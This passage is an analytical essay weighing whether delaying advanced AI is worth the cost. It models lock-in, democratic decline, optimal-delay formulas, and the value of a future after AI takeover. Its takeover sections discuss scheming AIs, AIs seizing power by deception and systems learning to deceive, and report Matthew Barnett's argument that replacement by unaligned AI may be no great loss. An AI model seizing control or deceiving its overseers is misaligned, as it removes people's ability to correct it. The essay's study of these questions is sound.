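Others are less convinced that anything will lock in. Holden Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, calls his main treatment of the subject "pretty hand-wavy", though he still finds lock-in plausible. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson distinguishes two processes that could stop values from changing. An immortal power with stable values could take over the world, or competition among many groups could slowly select the values that do best. If competition decides,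 the winning values depend on what it rewards, and a ten-point shift when AI arrives may have no lasting effect.

In other models, an action's effects may not last. The philosopher Christian Tarsney assumes a constant yearly chance of some event that wipes out the difference an action made. Duration is just as important in Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, where an action reduces the yearly risk of extinction for 1, 5, 50, 500 or 2,000 years. His examples include a law limiting the computing power available for AI, which the next government might repeal after five years, and a shield against asteroids, which could work for thousands. He says that actions that change the value of the future rather than its risks deserve a separate analysis, but we can model how long their effects last in the same way.

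Suppose that a change in influence has a 1% chance of vanishing each year, so that it lasts a century on average. In a future of a million equally good years, persistence is then about 0.01%, and the 8.1% loss shrinks to less than a thousandth of one percent. Without lock-in, persistence would reach one half only if half of the effect survived for about 435,000 years (own calculations). No political arrangement has come close to lasting that long, so we should treat persistence without lock-in as practically zero. With lock-in, it may be close to one. A middling value such as one half therefore makes most sense as a 50% chance that somebody fixes the change in place before it fades.

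A change could also stop mattering because people come to agree. If everyone reflects carefully, with help from AI that reasons about ethics better than any human, group B might end up wanting what group A wants. Much moral disagreement comes from factual disagreements, many of which AI could settle. A surprising number of people who read Forethought's drafts expected even a global dictator to work out what is good and pursue it.

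Forethought is sceptical, for several reasons. People now agree on the value of things like health and wealth partly because these serve almost any goal, and that agreement may break down once everyone has plenty. Small differences can also grow, just as two people walking in slightly different directions are still close after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Many people also don't want to follow the conclusions of a wiser version of themselves, and an AI that tried to explain those conclusions might fail to make them understand.

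This scepticism counts against a persistence of zero. But it also suggests that group A would drift in its own direction, so we should be less confident that A's future is worth more than three times as much as B's.

### Whose values measure the loss

The scores of 1 and 0.3 need a standard, and the obvious one is what we value now. If we score futures by how closely they match our present preferences, any drift away from those preferences lowers the score, whichever direction it takes. A long delay would then always seem to lose value, and so would any delay that gave people time to learn something.

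Whether a change in values counts as a loss depends on the standard used to judge it. A slave owner in 1750 who feared that people with different values would run the world a century later was right, and we are glad they did. But we can't conclude that waiting tends to improve values. Forethought points out that modern values shaped us, so naturally history seems to have been heading towards them. By other standards, the record is more mixed. Someone who thinks that more happy lives make the world better might regard the shift to smaller families as an enormous loss. If American women had gone on having at least four children each, the country would have more than a billion people. Factory farming, which did not exist in 1900, killed over 70 billion land animals in 2025.

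A second option is to judge the future by what we would endorse after long, well-informed reflection. A change that looks like a loss by our current values may then count as a gain, or the reverse. Suppose that during a delay most people stop caring about national sovereignty and start caring about farm animals. Many voters today would call the first a loss, but after reflection they might count both as improvements. However, we don't yet know what we would endorse. If there are objective moral truths, they may look strange to us. If there are none, people who reflect from different starting points may endorse different things, so a change could be a gain for some and a loss for others without anyone being mistaken.

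Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that society might preserve early twenty-first-century values and miss the progress that sustained reflection would bring, or that values might drift until they are worthless. Someone who worries only about drift will want AI to arrive soon, while people still hold today's values, but if AI locks values in, an early arrival would also lock in today's mistakes.

We can handle this uncertainty with a probability. Let q be the chance that the change in values is really an improvement, let G be the proportional gain in v if it is, and let L be the loss if it isn't. Then:

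Expected loss = k × ((1 − q) × L − q × G)

The delay is worthwhile if the expected loss is smaller than the break-even loss. With L and G both at 8.1% and full persistence, a 25% chance of improvement halves the expected loss to 4.1%, and a 50% chance reduces it to zero. If persistence is one half, the 25% chance gives an expected loss of 2.0%. Under these assumptions, the opening case's break-even loss of 11.1% would allow an L of 44% (own calculations).

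The gain and the loss needn't be equal. If the future is on course to be only a tenth as good as it could be, v can at worst fall to zero (leaving aside futures worse than nothing) but could rise tenfold. A delay with a 2% chance of putting humanity on track for the best feasible future would raise v from 0.1 to 0.118, a gain of 18% (own calculation). MacAskill's low estimates of v are therefore a reason to care about values, but they don't justify hurrying.

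On the other hand, bad changes may last longer than good ones. Dictators often want to entrench themselves, while open societies leave later generations free to reverse changes, including improvements. If a change is equally likely to be good or bad, but a bad change has a persistence of 0.75 and a good one 0.25, the expected loss is 2.0% (own calculation).

Some changes count as losses under either standard because they make reflection harder. Forethought notes that moral progress often depends on open debate, and that a dictator never has to hear an opposing argument. Someone unsure which values are right can still think that censorship makes people less likely to find out. *Democracy Report 2026*, by Nord, Altman and colleagues at V-Dem, a University of Gothenburg project that measures democracy, found that freedom of expression had substantially worsened in 44 countries since 2015 and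 improved in only 11.

### Recent democratic decline as a yardstick

V-Dem's data also give a rough sense of scale. Nord and colleagues find that 74% of the world's people lived in autocracies at the end of 2025, up from 50% in 2005. Our World in Data's *The world has recently become less democratic* (2022, updated April 2026) uses the same classification of countries and reports that the number of people in democracies fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025. The world had about 7.5 billion people in 2016, so roughly 48% of them lived in autocracies that year.

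If group A is democracies and group B is autocracies, v falls from 0.66 to 0.48 in nine years, a loss of 27%, or about 3.5% a year (own calculation). If advanced AI had been due in 2016 and governments had delayed it until 2025, only someone who put the starting risk of catastrophe above 27% could have justified the delay. At a persistence of one half, the loss is still 14%.

The 27% loss is very sensitive to how a few large countries are classified. V-Dem now classes India, with its 1.4 billion people, as an autocracy, but another measure, the Lexical Index, still classes it as a democracy. If we count India as a democracy in both years, the loss falls to 8.5%. Indonesia and Mexico are so close to the line between democracy and autocracy that V-Dem marks its own classification of them as uncertain. Counting them as democracies too reduces the loss to 3.4% (own calculations). Most of the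 apparent loss comes from these countries crossing the line, but crossing it didn't make their people 70% worse at shaping the future.

The starting date also matters, because 2016 was the peak, with 95 democracies. There were only 36 in 1975, so delaying AI from 1975 to 2016 would have coincided with a large improvement by the same measure. Our World in Data notes that democracy also declined in the 1930s and in the 1960s and 1970s, and that people reversed both declines. Political swings like these fade within decades, which fits a low persistence unless AI arrives at a low point.

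The most serious problem is that population share is a poor measure of influence over AI. A billion people whose country has no leading AI companies and little computing power may have less say than a few thousand people elsewhere. Weighting countries by the size of their economies reflects influence somewhat better. With that weighting, V-Dem's average score for liberal democracy, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by more than 36% from its peak of 0.60 in 2000, to about 0.38. If a fully democratic world is worth 1, a fully undemocratic one is worth 0.3, and value rises evenly between them, v fell by 21% in 25 years, or about 0.9% a year (own calculation). This decline is much slower than the one based on population share, although it is also measured from a peak.

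Weighting countries by economic size still doesn't capture how unevenly they share influence over AI. V-Dem attributes the sharp fall in the economy-weighted score between 2024 and 2025 to the United States, which lost its status as a liberal democracy but remains an electoral one. If the United States held half of all influence over AI, and its decline lowered the value of the future it would produce from 1 to 0.9, that alone would lower v by 0.05, more than two thirds of the effect of moving ten points of influence from A to B. The number of people living in autocracies wouldn't change.

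## How bad the avoided catastrophe would be

The calculation so far counts each future that a delay saves at its full value, because it sets the value of a catastrophe at zero. But the world after an AI takeover could be better or worse than nothing. The AI systems in charge might fill other galaxies with minds that enjoy their lives, with machinery that feels nothing, or with suffering.

Let w be the expected value of the future after a catastrophe, on the same scale as v.

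- Without the delay, the expected value of the future is p0 × v0 + (1 − p0) × w.
- With the delay, it is p1 × v1 + (1 − p1) × w.
- The delay is better if p1 × v1 is larger than p0 × v0 + (p1 − p0) × w.
- Dividing both sides by p1 × v0 shows that the proportional fall in v must be smaller than (p1 − p0)(1 − w/v0)/p1.

If w is the value of the future after a catastrophe and v is the value without one, before any loss from the delay, the break-even loss is its value at w = 0 multiplied by 1 − w/v. A delay that cuts the risk from 20% to 15% breaks even at a 5.9% loss when w is zero, but at 2.9% when w is half of v. If w equals v, the delay can't justify any loss, because avoiding the catastrophe gains nothing. If w is negative, the break-even loss is higher than at w = 0 (own calculations).

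| Value of the future after a catastrophe, as a share of v | Break-even loss when risk falls from 20% to 15% | From 20% to 10% | From 50% to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 11.8% | 22.2% | 67% |
| −0.5 | 8.8% | 16.7% | 50% |
| 0 | 5.9% | 11.1% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 2.9% | 5.6% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the future after the catastrophe (worth w) would be better than the future without it (worth v), a delay is worthwhile only if it improves values. For example, if w is fixed at 1.2 times the initial v, a delay that cuts the risk from 20% to 10% would have to raise v by at least 2.2% (own calculation).

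By definition, a catastrophe loses most of the future's value, so a takeover that left most of it intact would not count as one. But people who put the risk at 20% are usually estimating the chance that AI kills everyone or takes control, and they may disagree about how much value those outcomes would destroy. So p here is the chance of avoiding both extinction and takeover, regardless of how much value would survive a takeover.

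The level of v, which used to cancel out, now matters. If humans would achieve 90% of the best feasible future, a takeover worth 5% of it is close to a total loss. If humans would achieve only 10%, as MacAskill suggests, the same takeover is half as good as survival. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) is more pessimistic, guessing in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that a world run on a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than 10% of the value of the best world, and that a world left to ordinary human decisions would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise. Human rule would then be worth under 1% of the best world. A takeover with one chance in 200 of producing the best world, and otherwise producing nothing, would be worth at least half as much as human rule (own calculation).

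### Barnett's argument that a takeover need not be a vast loss

Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that the usual case for delaying AI depends on an unstated preference for the human species. He was writing for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time. Many of them combine Bostrom's astronomical waste argument with the claim that delay makes AI safer. Barnett gives three reasons for thinking the two don't fit together.

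- **A takeover replaces humans but doesn't end civilisation.** An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would also destroy every later civilisation. AI systems that killed or displaced us could still spread through the galaxies and create things of value.
- **An impartial view gives no species priority.** A utilitarian who wants as much wellbeing as possible should count the wellbeing of an AI as much as that of a human.
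- **Evidence that AI values would be worse is lacking.** Barnett says that effective altruists rarely argue in detail that AI systems would lack consciousness or would care less about wellbeing than humans do. Without evidence, he says, one could as easily assume that AI values would be better.

If the argument works, supporters of delay for the sake of the far future have not shown that w is well below v. Barnett does not claim to have proved they are equal. He accepts that someone could build a consistent utilitarian case for delay, for example by showing that misaligned AI would cause immense suffering. He also calls human extinction terrible for everyone alive at the time.

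Barnett then bases his case for speed on people alive today. If a ten-year pause halved a 2% risk, about 8.3% of the world's population would die during it, but each person's risk from AI would fall by only one percentage point. He thinks even a two-year pause would not be worthwhile on this comparison.

The test gives a different result in the opening case, where the risk falls from 20% to 10%. If a catastrophe kills everyone, 80% of people alive today can expect to survive without the delay. With the delay, 91.7% live to see advanced AI and 90% of those survive its arrival, so 82.5% survive overall (own calculation). Delay comes out ahead even on the assumption that AI would otherwise have prevented every death in those ten years. If a takeover spared most people, the comparison would favor not delaying.

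### Whether a civilisation run by AI would be worth much

Barnett's first premise is true, since a machine that has taken over the world will presumably go on doing something, but the value of that activity depends on what it is. One of his critics cited Nate Soares, a prominent advocate of halting superintelligence research, who expects a takeover most likely to lead to a universe with little or no conscious experience, roughly as good as an empty one. In that case w is close to zero even though an advanced industrial system survives.

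*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* opposes building superintelligence, and its online material responds to the charge of favouring humans. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* says that a future full of strange minds would be welcome, but that most possible minds wouldn't want such variety. A superintelligence that didn't want it could use its head start to take all the resources in its region of the universe, leaving no room for anyone else, including AI systems with better values.

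So someone can value alien minds as much as human ones and still fear a takeover. But the argument depends on AI systems being like arbitrary samples from all possible minds. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, expects them to think much as we do in many relevant ways. He would let even unaligned AIs have some control over the future, as he would let human children who don't share his exact values. He calls the preference for human values over AI values "largely arbitrary and baseless" from an impartial standpoint.

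Barnett's critics replied that any moral view involves drawing a line somewhere. He counts beings with preferences or feelings and leaves out rocks and plants, and one commenter asked why that line was less arbitrary than caring about what humans care about. Barnett, who does not believe in objective moral truths, answered that he was using a standard utilitarian view and that his argument doesn't apply to people who reject utilitarianism. Even for a utilitarian, giving AI welfare equal weight doesn't make an AI civilisation as valuable as a human one. If each being's welfare counts equally, a planet of ten billion happy people is still far better than a planet of ten happy machines.

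Other commenters appealed to the preferences of people alive now, who mostly want humanity to continue. Unbuilt AI systems have no preferences, so not building them does not wrong them. Barnett doubted that the human preference is strong, because people save little for distant generations. One commenter pointed out that this is weak evidence, since a single family's savings have almost no effect on whether humanity survives.

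In a thought experiment, Barnett also compared two scenarios. In one, everyone alive enjoys a hundred years of utopia and dies peacefully, and conscious aliens then settle the Earth. In the other, everyone suffers for two years and dies painfully, and different humans take over. Barnett suspects that most people would choose the first, and he is probably right, but the scenarios differ mainly in what happens to people alive today. To learn how much people care about who comes next, we would have to give everyone alive the same hundred years in both.

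### Replacement by AI and replacement by our children

Barnett compares replacement by AI with ordinary generational change. Nearly all the humans alive now, whom he calls "shumanity," will be dead within about a century, and their particular values will be gone too. People don't usually call this an existential catastrophe, because other humans replace those who die. He says it isn't obvious that the result would be much worse if AI systems replaced them instead.

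One commenter answered that our descendants inherit our genes and culture, which preserve our values far more reliably than anything we know how to build into AI. Each generation struggles to pass on what it cares about and partly succeeds, and the commenter saw no sense in giving up because the success is only partial. The commenter also thought that people alive now have obligations to the next generation, so they have no right to give away its influence.

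The essay *The heritability of human values* gives some support to the genetic part of this reply by citing behaviour-genetic studies in which many human values are partly heritable. But heritability measures how far genes explain the differences between people, so we can learn little from it about what all humans share, such as attachment to their children, and those shared traits are what an AI would be most likely to lack. Genes also can't explain why attitudes to slavery changed so much after 1750. Most of that change was cultural, and AI systems trained on human writing inherit a good deal of culture. Barnett similarly objected that the AI systems in question would not be arbitrary, because our data and training methods would shape them.

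How strongly the comparison with generations supports a high w depends on lock-in. Suppose, for illustration, that we judge the future by today's values, that each 25-year generation keeps 95% of what its parents valued, and that an AI takeover would permanently preserve 10% of what we value now.

- If humans drift for 1,000 years before anything settles, they keep about 13% of today's values, and the AI future looks more than three quarters as good as the human one.
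- If humans settle their values when AI arrives in ten years, they keep about 98%, and the AI future is worth about a tenth as much (own calculations).

So Barnett's comparison works best when human values would keep changing anyway. But then a change in values during a ten-year delay wouldn't last either, so it would cause little loss for the added safety to outweigh.

### If the AI systems feel nothing

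Several commenters thought that an AI civilisation might contain no conscious experience, and therefore nothing that matters morally. Barnett replied that many effective altruists should expect AI to be conscious, because they accept functionalism, the theory that the right kind of information processing produces a mind whatever it runs on. He added that many arguments for AI risk assume that AI systems have goals and preferences, so the risk of a takeover would be lower if they had no preferences. This reply is only partly successful, because a system might pursue a goal dangerously without feeling anything. One critic considered it an open question whether such goals matter morally.

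Suppose that the AI systems in charge after a takeover have a 50% chance of being conscious, and that their future is worth 0.8v if they are and nothing otherwise. Then w is 0.4v, and the break-even loss in the opening case falls from 11.1% to 6.7%. But humans might also fill the universe mostly with digital minds, and that future would also be worth little if no digital mind can be conscious. The same 50% would then apply to v, the ratio of w to v would return to 0.8, and the break-even loss would be 2.2% (own calculations).

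Doubt about machine consciousness is therefore a reason for delay only if humans in control would be more likely than AIs in control to create conscious minds. Barnett asked for evidence of this in his earlier *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, which argued that without it, alignment work is plausibly neutral on a total utilitarian view. One reason to expect it is that people know they are conscious and would not want to hand the galaxies to beings that feel nothing, so they have a motive to investigate first whether machines are conscious. An AI that took power to pursue an unrelated goal would have no such motive.

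### Waiting to find out

One commenter argued that because we know so little about AI values, we should wait and study them. The commenter added that we are still bad at telling what an AI is thinking, and that this will get harder as systems learn to deceive. Barnett thought the uncertainty gave us no more reason to slow down than to speed up, because AI values might be better than ours, in which case delay would wrongly entrench human values. He also objected to committing to a pause on a 51% chance that it helps, since slight changes in the evidence would keep reversing the policy.

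But symmetric ignorance doesn't imply that w equals v. If an AI future is equally likely to be half as good as a human one or one and a half times as good, it is as good on average. If it is equally likely to be a tenth as good or ten times as good, it is about five times as good on average (own calculation). Both guesses look balanced, the first by addition and the second by multiplication, so ignorance alone doesn't determine the ratio of w to v.

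Keeping control also lets people hand it over later, which matters because they probably can't get it back once they lose it to a superintelligence. Under the milder guess, w is either 0.5 or 1.5 and v is 1. If people choose without knowing which value of w is true, they get an average of 1 whether they keep control or hand it over. If they wait and learn the answer, they can keep control in the bad case and get 1, or hand it over in the good case and get 1.5, for an average of 1.25. A one-in-five chance of learning the answer and acting on it therefore raises expected value by 5% (own calculations).

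Barnett doubts that delay would add much safety or that people would use the time well. He thinks they might spend it making AI serve existing biases and social arrangements. Bentham's Bulldog similarly expects that humans would refuse to create an enormous population of barely happy beings, even if they discovered that this was the best possible future. Both objections lower the one-in-five chance, but they don't make the effect of waiting negative unless waiting makes people less willing to hand over power than they are now. Bentham's Bulldog takes that possibility seriously, and is wary of measures that prevent a handover in the short term because they may prevent it for good.

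That essay makes a case for an excellent future run by AI, but it gives little reason to expect a good takeover. Before any handover, Bentham's Bulldog wants strong evidence that the AI systems aren't scheming, a record of good decisions in lower-stakes work such as running a company, stable preferences, and a willingness to change their moral views. An AI that seized power by deception would fail the first of these tests. The blogger also worries about amoral, profit-maximising AI systems gaining most of the world's resources. A handover that people chose after proper testing would count as survival, so the better such a future looks, the higher v should be.

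A delay could also improve w itself. One commenter suggested using a pause to study which traits make AI systems good at forming peaceful coalitions, and to keep them from first appearing in the middle of a fight between rival AI systems. If a delay left the chance of survival at 80% but raised w from 0.2 to 0.4, the gain would offset a 5% fall in v from a starting value of 1 (own calculation). Barnett agreed that a short period of careful work could help if it had no other downsides, but he expects a real pause to require surveillance and coercion that would do lasting harm.

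### Consistency about whose values matter

Whether a more coercive human government would do lasting harm, and whether replacement by AI would matter much, are both partly judgements about values, and those judgements must be consistent. Someone who considers a shift of power from democrats to autocrats a heavy loss needs a reason to consider a shift from all humans to AI a lighter one. The survival of some civilisation can't be that reason, because civilisation would also survive under autocrats.

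The earlier example, in which influence moves from 80/20 to 70/30 during a delay, puts a number on this if the shift is permanent. The comparison depends on two gaps: how far a future run by AI falls short of A's (1 − w), and how far B's falls short of it (1 − b). The delay is better if

(1 − w)/(1 − b) > 0.2 + 0.1 × p1/(p1 − p0)

| Risk of catastrophe falls from | How many times larger the AI gap must be than the gap for B |
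|---|---|
| 50% to 25% | 0.5 |
| 20% to 10% | 1.1 |
| 20% to 15% | 1.9 |
| 10% to 9% | 9.3 |

In the opening case, a delay that moves ten points of influence to autocrats is worthwhile if AI rule would fall short of a future worth 1 by at least 1.1 times as much as autocratic rule would (own calculations). If B's future is worth 0.3, then w, the value of the future under AI rule, must be below 0.23. Somebody who thinks that values matter much less might put B's future at 0.95 and the AI's at 0.9. The AI's shortfall is still twice B's, so the delay is still worthwhile. Whether to delay therefore depends on how bad AI rule is compared with bad human rule, and thinking that values matter little in general isn't enough to favour speed.

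Most people who fear autocracy would probably say that AI rule is worse. Dictators feel pain and usually love somebody, and an AI may do neither. There are respectable reasons to disagree. A dictator may want to punish enemies forever, while an AI that is indifferent to us would have no reason to, and an AI trained on much human moral argument might treat strangers better than the average dictator does. But anyone who wants to hurry AI because human values are getting worse needs some reason like these to think that AI rule would not be worse.

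Barnett can point out that many of the harms he fears from a pause fall on people alive today, an argument that doesn't require any view about the far future. If he also counts the lost freedom as a loss that lasts into the far future, he needs to explain why human rule without freedom falls so far short of a good future when AI rule doesn't. The answer also depends on the standard for judging values. Both changes are probably losses by today's values, but we might approve of either after long reflection.

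### Extinction with no successors

None of the arguments for a high w apply if everybody dies and no AI civilisation follows. This could happen if AI helps someone make a pathogen that kills all humans before machines can maintain themselves, or if AI systems kill the people who run their power plants and then stop working. In either case, w is close to zero. Barnett accepts that the astronomical waste argument applies in full to an event that ends intelligent life, but he denies that a takeover is such an event.

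Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute sometimes distinguished "x-risk", a threat to all intelligent life originating on Earth, including AI, from "hx-risk", a threat to humans, according to AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion*. The article, which attacks utilitarian thinking at AI companies, presents the distinction as a way to play down human extinction. Barnett's 2024 post, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, uses the term "human species preservationism" for the view that only the survival of our species matters. People who hold this view would give both kinds of extinction a w of zero.

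For everyone else, the two risks need separate entries. Let t be the chance of takeover, with w now the value of a future after takeover only, and let extinction without successors be worth zero. The break-even loss is then ((p1 − p0) − (t0 − t1) × w/v)/p1. Suppose that the 20% risk in the opening case consists of 15 points of takeover and 5 points of extinction, that w is 0.8 times v, and that a delay removes ten points in total (own calculations):

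- If all ten points come from takeover, the delay can cover a loss of 2.2%.
- If it halves both risks, it can cover 4.4%.
- If it removes the whole extinction risk and five points of takeover, it can cover 6.7%.

Someone with a high w should therefore care a lot about which disasters a delay prevents. Reducing risk by one percentage point through laboratory controls on dangerous biology might be worth more than the same reduction through alignment research. That person should also worry more about a deadly pandemic or war during the delay. If w is half of v, one extra percentage point of extinction risk from those causes would cancel out a two-point cut in takeover risk (own calculation).

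## How long to wait when safety improves and values decline

The opening case compares a ten-year delay with no delay, but governments could also choose three years or thirty. Suppose that AI risk halves every ten years, as it does in that case, and that conditional value falls by 1.2% a year. The two effects then cancel after ten years, but a delay of about four and a half years would still raise expected value by 1.2% (own calculation). A shorter delay may be worthwhile even when a long one isn't, because the early years of safety work remove the most risk, while values fall at the same rate throughout.

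### When one more year stops paying

A short model posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2021 gives a rule for when to stop waiting, assuming values don't change. People can build superintelligence at any time, and building it either secures the future or causes human extinction. Each year they wait, they face a background risk, h, of a catastrophe from other causes, such as war or an engineered pandemic.

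- The chance of getting through a delay of D years without such a catastrophe is e^(−hD).
- The chance of then surviving the arrival of AI is p, which rises with D as safety research advances.
- The chance of a good outcome is the product, e^(−hD) × p.
- One more year shrinks the first factor by a proportion h and raises the second by the growth rate of p.

Waiting therefore helps as long as p grows faster than h. Growth here is proportional, so a rise in p from 0.50 to 0.51 counts as 2%, and a rise from 0.90 to 0.91 counts as 1.1%.

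In the model's example, AI risk falls by 10% a year and background risk is 0.1% a year. If AI risk is r, a year of research removes about 0.1r, so p = 1 − r grows by a proportion of about 0.1r/(1 − r). This growth equals the background risk when r is 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. People should therefore wait until AI risk has fallen to 1% and then launch, however high it was at the start.

If background risk never drops below some fixed level, people should eventually launch even if AI is still very dangerous, because otherwise something else will kill them. Under the rule, the right time to launch also depends on who is deciding. A government that puts its own chance of destruction at 1% a year, perhaps because it fears a nuclear attack, would launch when AI risk reached 9% (own calculation). Publishing a safety technique could backfire if it made the risk acceptable to that government long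 before it was acceptable for humanity.

### Adding a yearly fall in values

Suppose conditional value, v, falls by a proportion d for each year of waiting. The quantity to maximise becomes e^(−hD) × p × v, and waiting is worthwhile only while p grows at a rate above h + d a year. A 1% fall in v reduces expected value as much as a 1% chance of extinction, but the two should be counted separately. A war during the delay counts towards h if it kills everyone and towards d if it leaves survivors with worse values.

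The following steps use the example's numbers and a starting risk of 20% (all own calculations):

1. At a risk of r, p grows by 0.1 × r/(1 − r) a year.
2. Waiting stops paying when that growth equals 0.001 + d.
3. Solving for r gives the risk at which to launch, (0.001 + d)/(0.101 + d).
4. Risk after D years is 0.2 × e^(−0.1D), so the best delay is 10 × ln(0.2/r) years, with r from step 3.

If d is 1%, the launch risk is 0.011/0.111, or 9.9%, and the best delay is 10 × ln(2.02), or 7.0 years.

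| Yearly fall in conditional value | AI risk at which to launch | Best delay | Gain in expected value over launching at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 30 years | 20% |
| 0.5% | 5.7% | 13 years | 9.3% |
| 1% | 9.9% | 7 years | 4.2% |
| 2% | 17.4% | 1.4 years | 0.3% |
| 2.4% or more | 20% | none | none |

The limit of 2.4% comes from the first year of delay, when research removes about two points of risk. This raises p from 0.8 by 2.5%, and background risk reduces the gain by 0.1 points. If values fall faster than 2.4% a year, even the first year of delay lowers expected value, and every later year is worse because less risk remains to remove. The limit rises steeply with the starting risk, from 0.4% a year at 5% to 1.0% at 10% and 9.9% at 50%.

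The limit also falls if a takeover would leave something of value. Suppose the whole 20% risk is of takeover, the AI systems would produce a future half as good as ours, and the background disasters would leave nobody. The limit then drops from 2.4% to 1.1% a year (own calculation).

Waiting too long is worse than launching too early. Someone who waits thirty years because they believe values are stable, when v is falling by 1% a year, ends up 11% worse off than if they had launched at once. Someone who launches after seven years because they believe v is falling, when it is stable, still gains 12% instead of 20% (own calculations).

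If d is equally likely to be zero or 2% and no one can tell which, the best fixed delay is 7.7 years, which gains 4.5% on average. But if people can find out within the first year and a half, they can launch then if d is 2% and wait until year thirty if it is zero, for an average gain of about 10% (own calculations). A delay that governments can end early is therefore worth much more than a fixed one, as long as they can recognise a decline in values and agree to act on it.

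### Values that improve before they decline

Values might improve early in a delay, through public debate and better laws, and decline later because of political exhaustion or the rise of a hostile power. The adjusted rule is to keep waiting as long as the growth of v plus the growth of p exceeds background risk.

Suppose that conditional value, v, starts by growing 1% a year and that this growth falls by 0.2 points each year. It peaks in year five, about 2.5% above where it started, and then declines faster and faster. With the same safety progress and background risk as before, the best delay is nine years (own calculation). The delay continues for four years after the peak because in year five safety work is still raising p by 1.4% a year, while v is momentarily flat. By year nine, v has lost most of its gain. So evidence that values are getting worse justifies ending a delay only if they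 are getting worse faster than AI is getting safer.

Rough guesses by two Forethought researchers rise by about 3% and 5% a year, respectively, between 2027 and 2035 (own calculation) and are lower again for 2045.

Looking only one year ahead can mislead when values decline first and recover later. Suppose that v falls by 3% a year for five years, recovers at the same rate for the next five, and then stays level. In the first year the loss is larger than the growth in p, so launching at once looks best under the one-year rule. But a thirty-year delay would gain 20%, because the decline would be over long before the delay ended (own calculation). Past declines in democracy, including the one in the 1930s, did reverse. Whether to wait out a decline depends on whether people expect the recovery to come before AI does.

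### What else could go wrong while waiting

The background risk of 0.1% a year is an assumption. McAleese (2022) made an earlier attempt to estimate it in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, using figures from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. The paper distinguishes state risks, which build up for as long as the world stays vulnerable, from step risks, which come all at once with a new technology.

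State risks from asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, climate change and natural pandemics add up to only about 0.003% a year. McAleese guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have carried a 50% existential risk, and that each year of alignment research lowers that risk by about one percentage point, some 300 times as much as a year of state risk adds. On those numbers alone, people could wait a thousand years.

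But step risks from other technologies, mainly engineered pandemics, total about 8% over the century, close to the 10% that Ord gives for AI. An aligned superintelligence might protect people from these risks, which is a reason to want it before those technologies arrive. McAleese concludes that delay lowers total risk if these other dangers are small or shrinking, and may raise it if they are large or growing. The calculation covers only the chance of catastrophe. It includes war and climate change because they could make cooperation on AI harder, and it has no separate term for a world that survives with worse values.

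Adding a fall in v changes the result substantially. If risk falls from 50% by one point a year, p grows by 2% in the first year and by 1% in the fiftieth. If the 8% is spread evenly, at about 0.08% a year, a fall in v of less than 0.9% a year wouldn't shorten the fifty-year delay, a fall of 1.5% would cut it to 13 years, and a fall of more than 1.9% would rule out any delay (own calculations). The delays are longer than in the earlier table because the risk starts higher and because McAleese assumes that research removes a full point every year, whereas in the simpler model it removes less each year.

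Step risks also make the arrival date of a dangerous technology matter. Suppose a technology with a 1-in-30 chance of killing everyone arrives in year ten unless people already have safe superintelligence. In the example with a starting risk of 20% and stable values, waiting thirty years is still best despite the extra danger. If v falls by 0.5% a year, launching just before year ten gains 9.1%, while waiting the full 13 years gains 5.7% (own calculations).

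The economics paper *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes a more general argument against slowing down. It models the yearly risk of catastrophe as depending on how advanced technology is. If the current levels of technology are dangerous, moving through them faster shortens the time spent at risk, while stopping prolongs the risk until a catastrophe happens. The model also includes richer societies' willingness to pay more for safety, so risk may first rise and then fall as technology advances.

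This result applies to speeding up all technology together, whereas a delay would slow only AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample: if safety measures improve over time however fast the dangerous technology advances, then speeding up that technology can reduce the chance of long-run survival to zero. People who favour a delay believe something like this is true of alignment research. The result counts more against a delay if biotechnology keeps advancing while AI that could defend against its dangers does not. If background risk were 0.5% a year instead of 0.1%, the best delay in the example would shrink from 30 years to 14 with no change in values (own calculation).

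### Fast to the harbour, then a short pause

Bostrom (2026) arrives at much shorter delays than these. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would give them the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. He finds that if the only choice were between launching now and never, launching would lengthen the average life as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%.

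When people can choose the date, the loss from waiting is the 2.5% of them who die each year. Under his formula, the best time to launch is when AI risk falls to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + c), where m0 is the death rate before superintelligence, m1 is the death rate afterwards, and c is the rate at which risk falls. If risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is after eight months, when risk is 18.6% (own calculation). By comparison, the best delay is thirty years in the model that counts the whole future.

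Bostrom suggests launching earlier than someone who cares about the whole future might, because he considers only people alive today and leaves the impersonal perspective for later work. In his formula, deaths have the same effect as a decline in values because both make a successful launch worth less each year. Such a person would launch as early as he suggests only if the value of a successful launch were falling by about 2.3% a year (own calculation).

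Bostrom doesn't model value change. He gives life after superintelligence a quality weight, but that weight doesn't depend on the launch date. He discusses political change, warning for example that the means of enforcing a pause could push the world in a more totalitarian direction, but he leaves it out of his formulas. If the quality of life after superintelligence fell by just over 0.2% for each year of waiting, even the eight-month delay would no longer be worthwhile (own calculation).

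Bostrom's advice changes when he lets the speed of safety progress vary over time. Before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can study AGI itself and use it to help them, so he expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, then perhaps a year of fast progress, several years at the pre-AGI pace, and very little after that. The best plan is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

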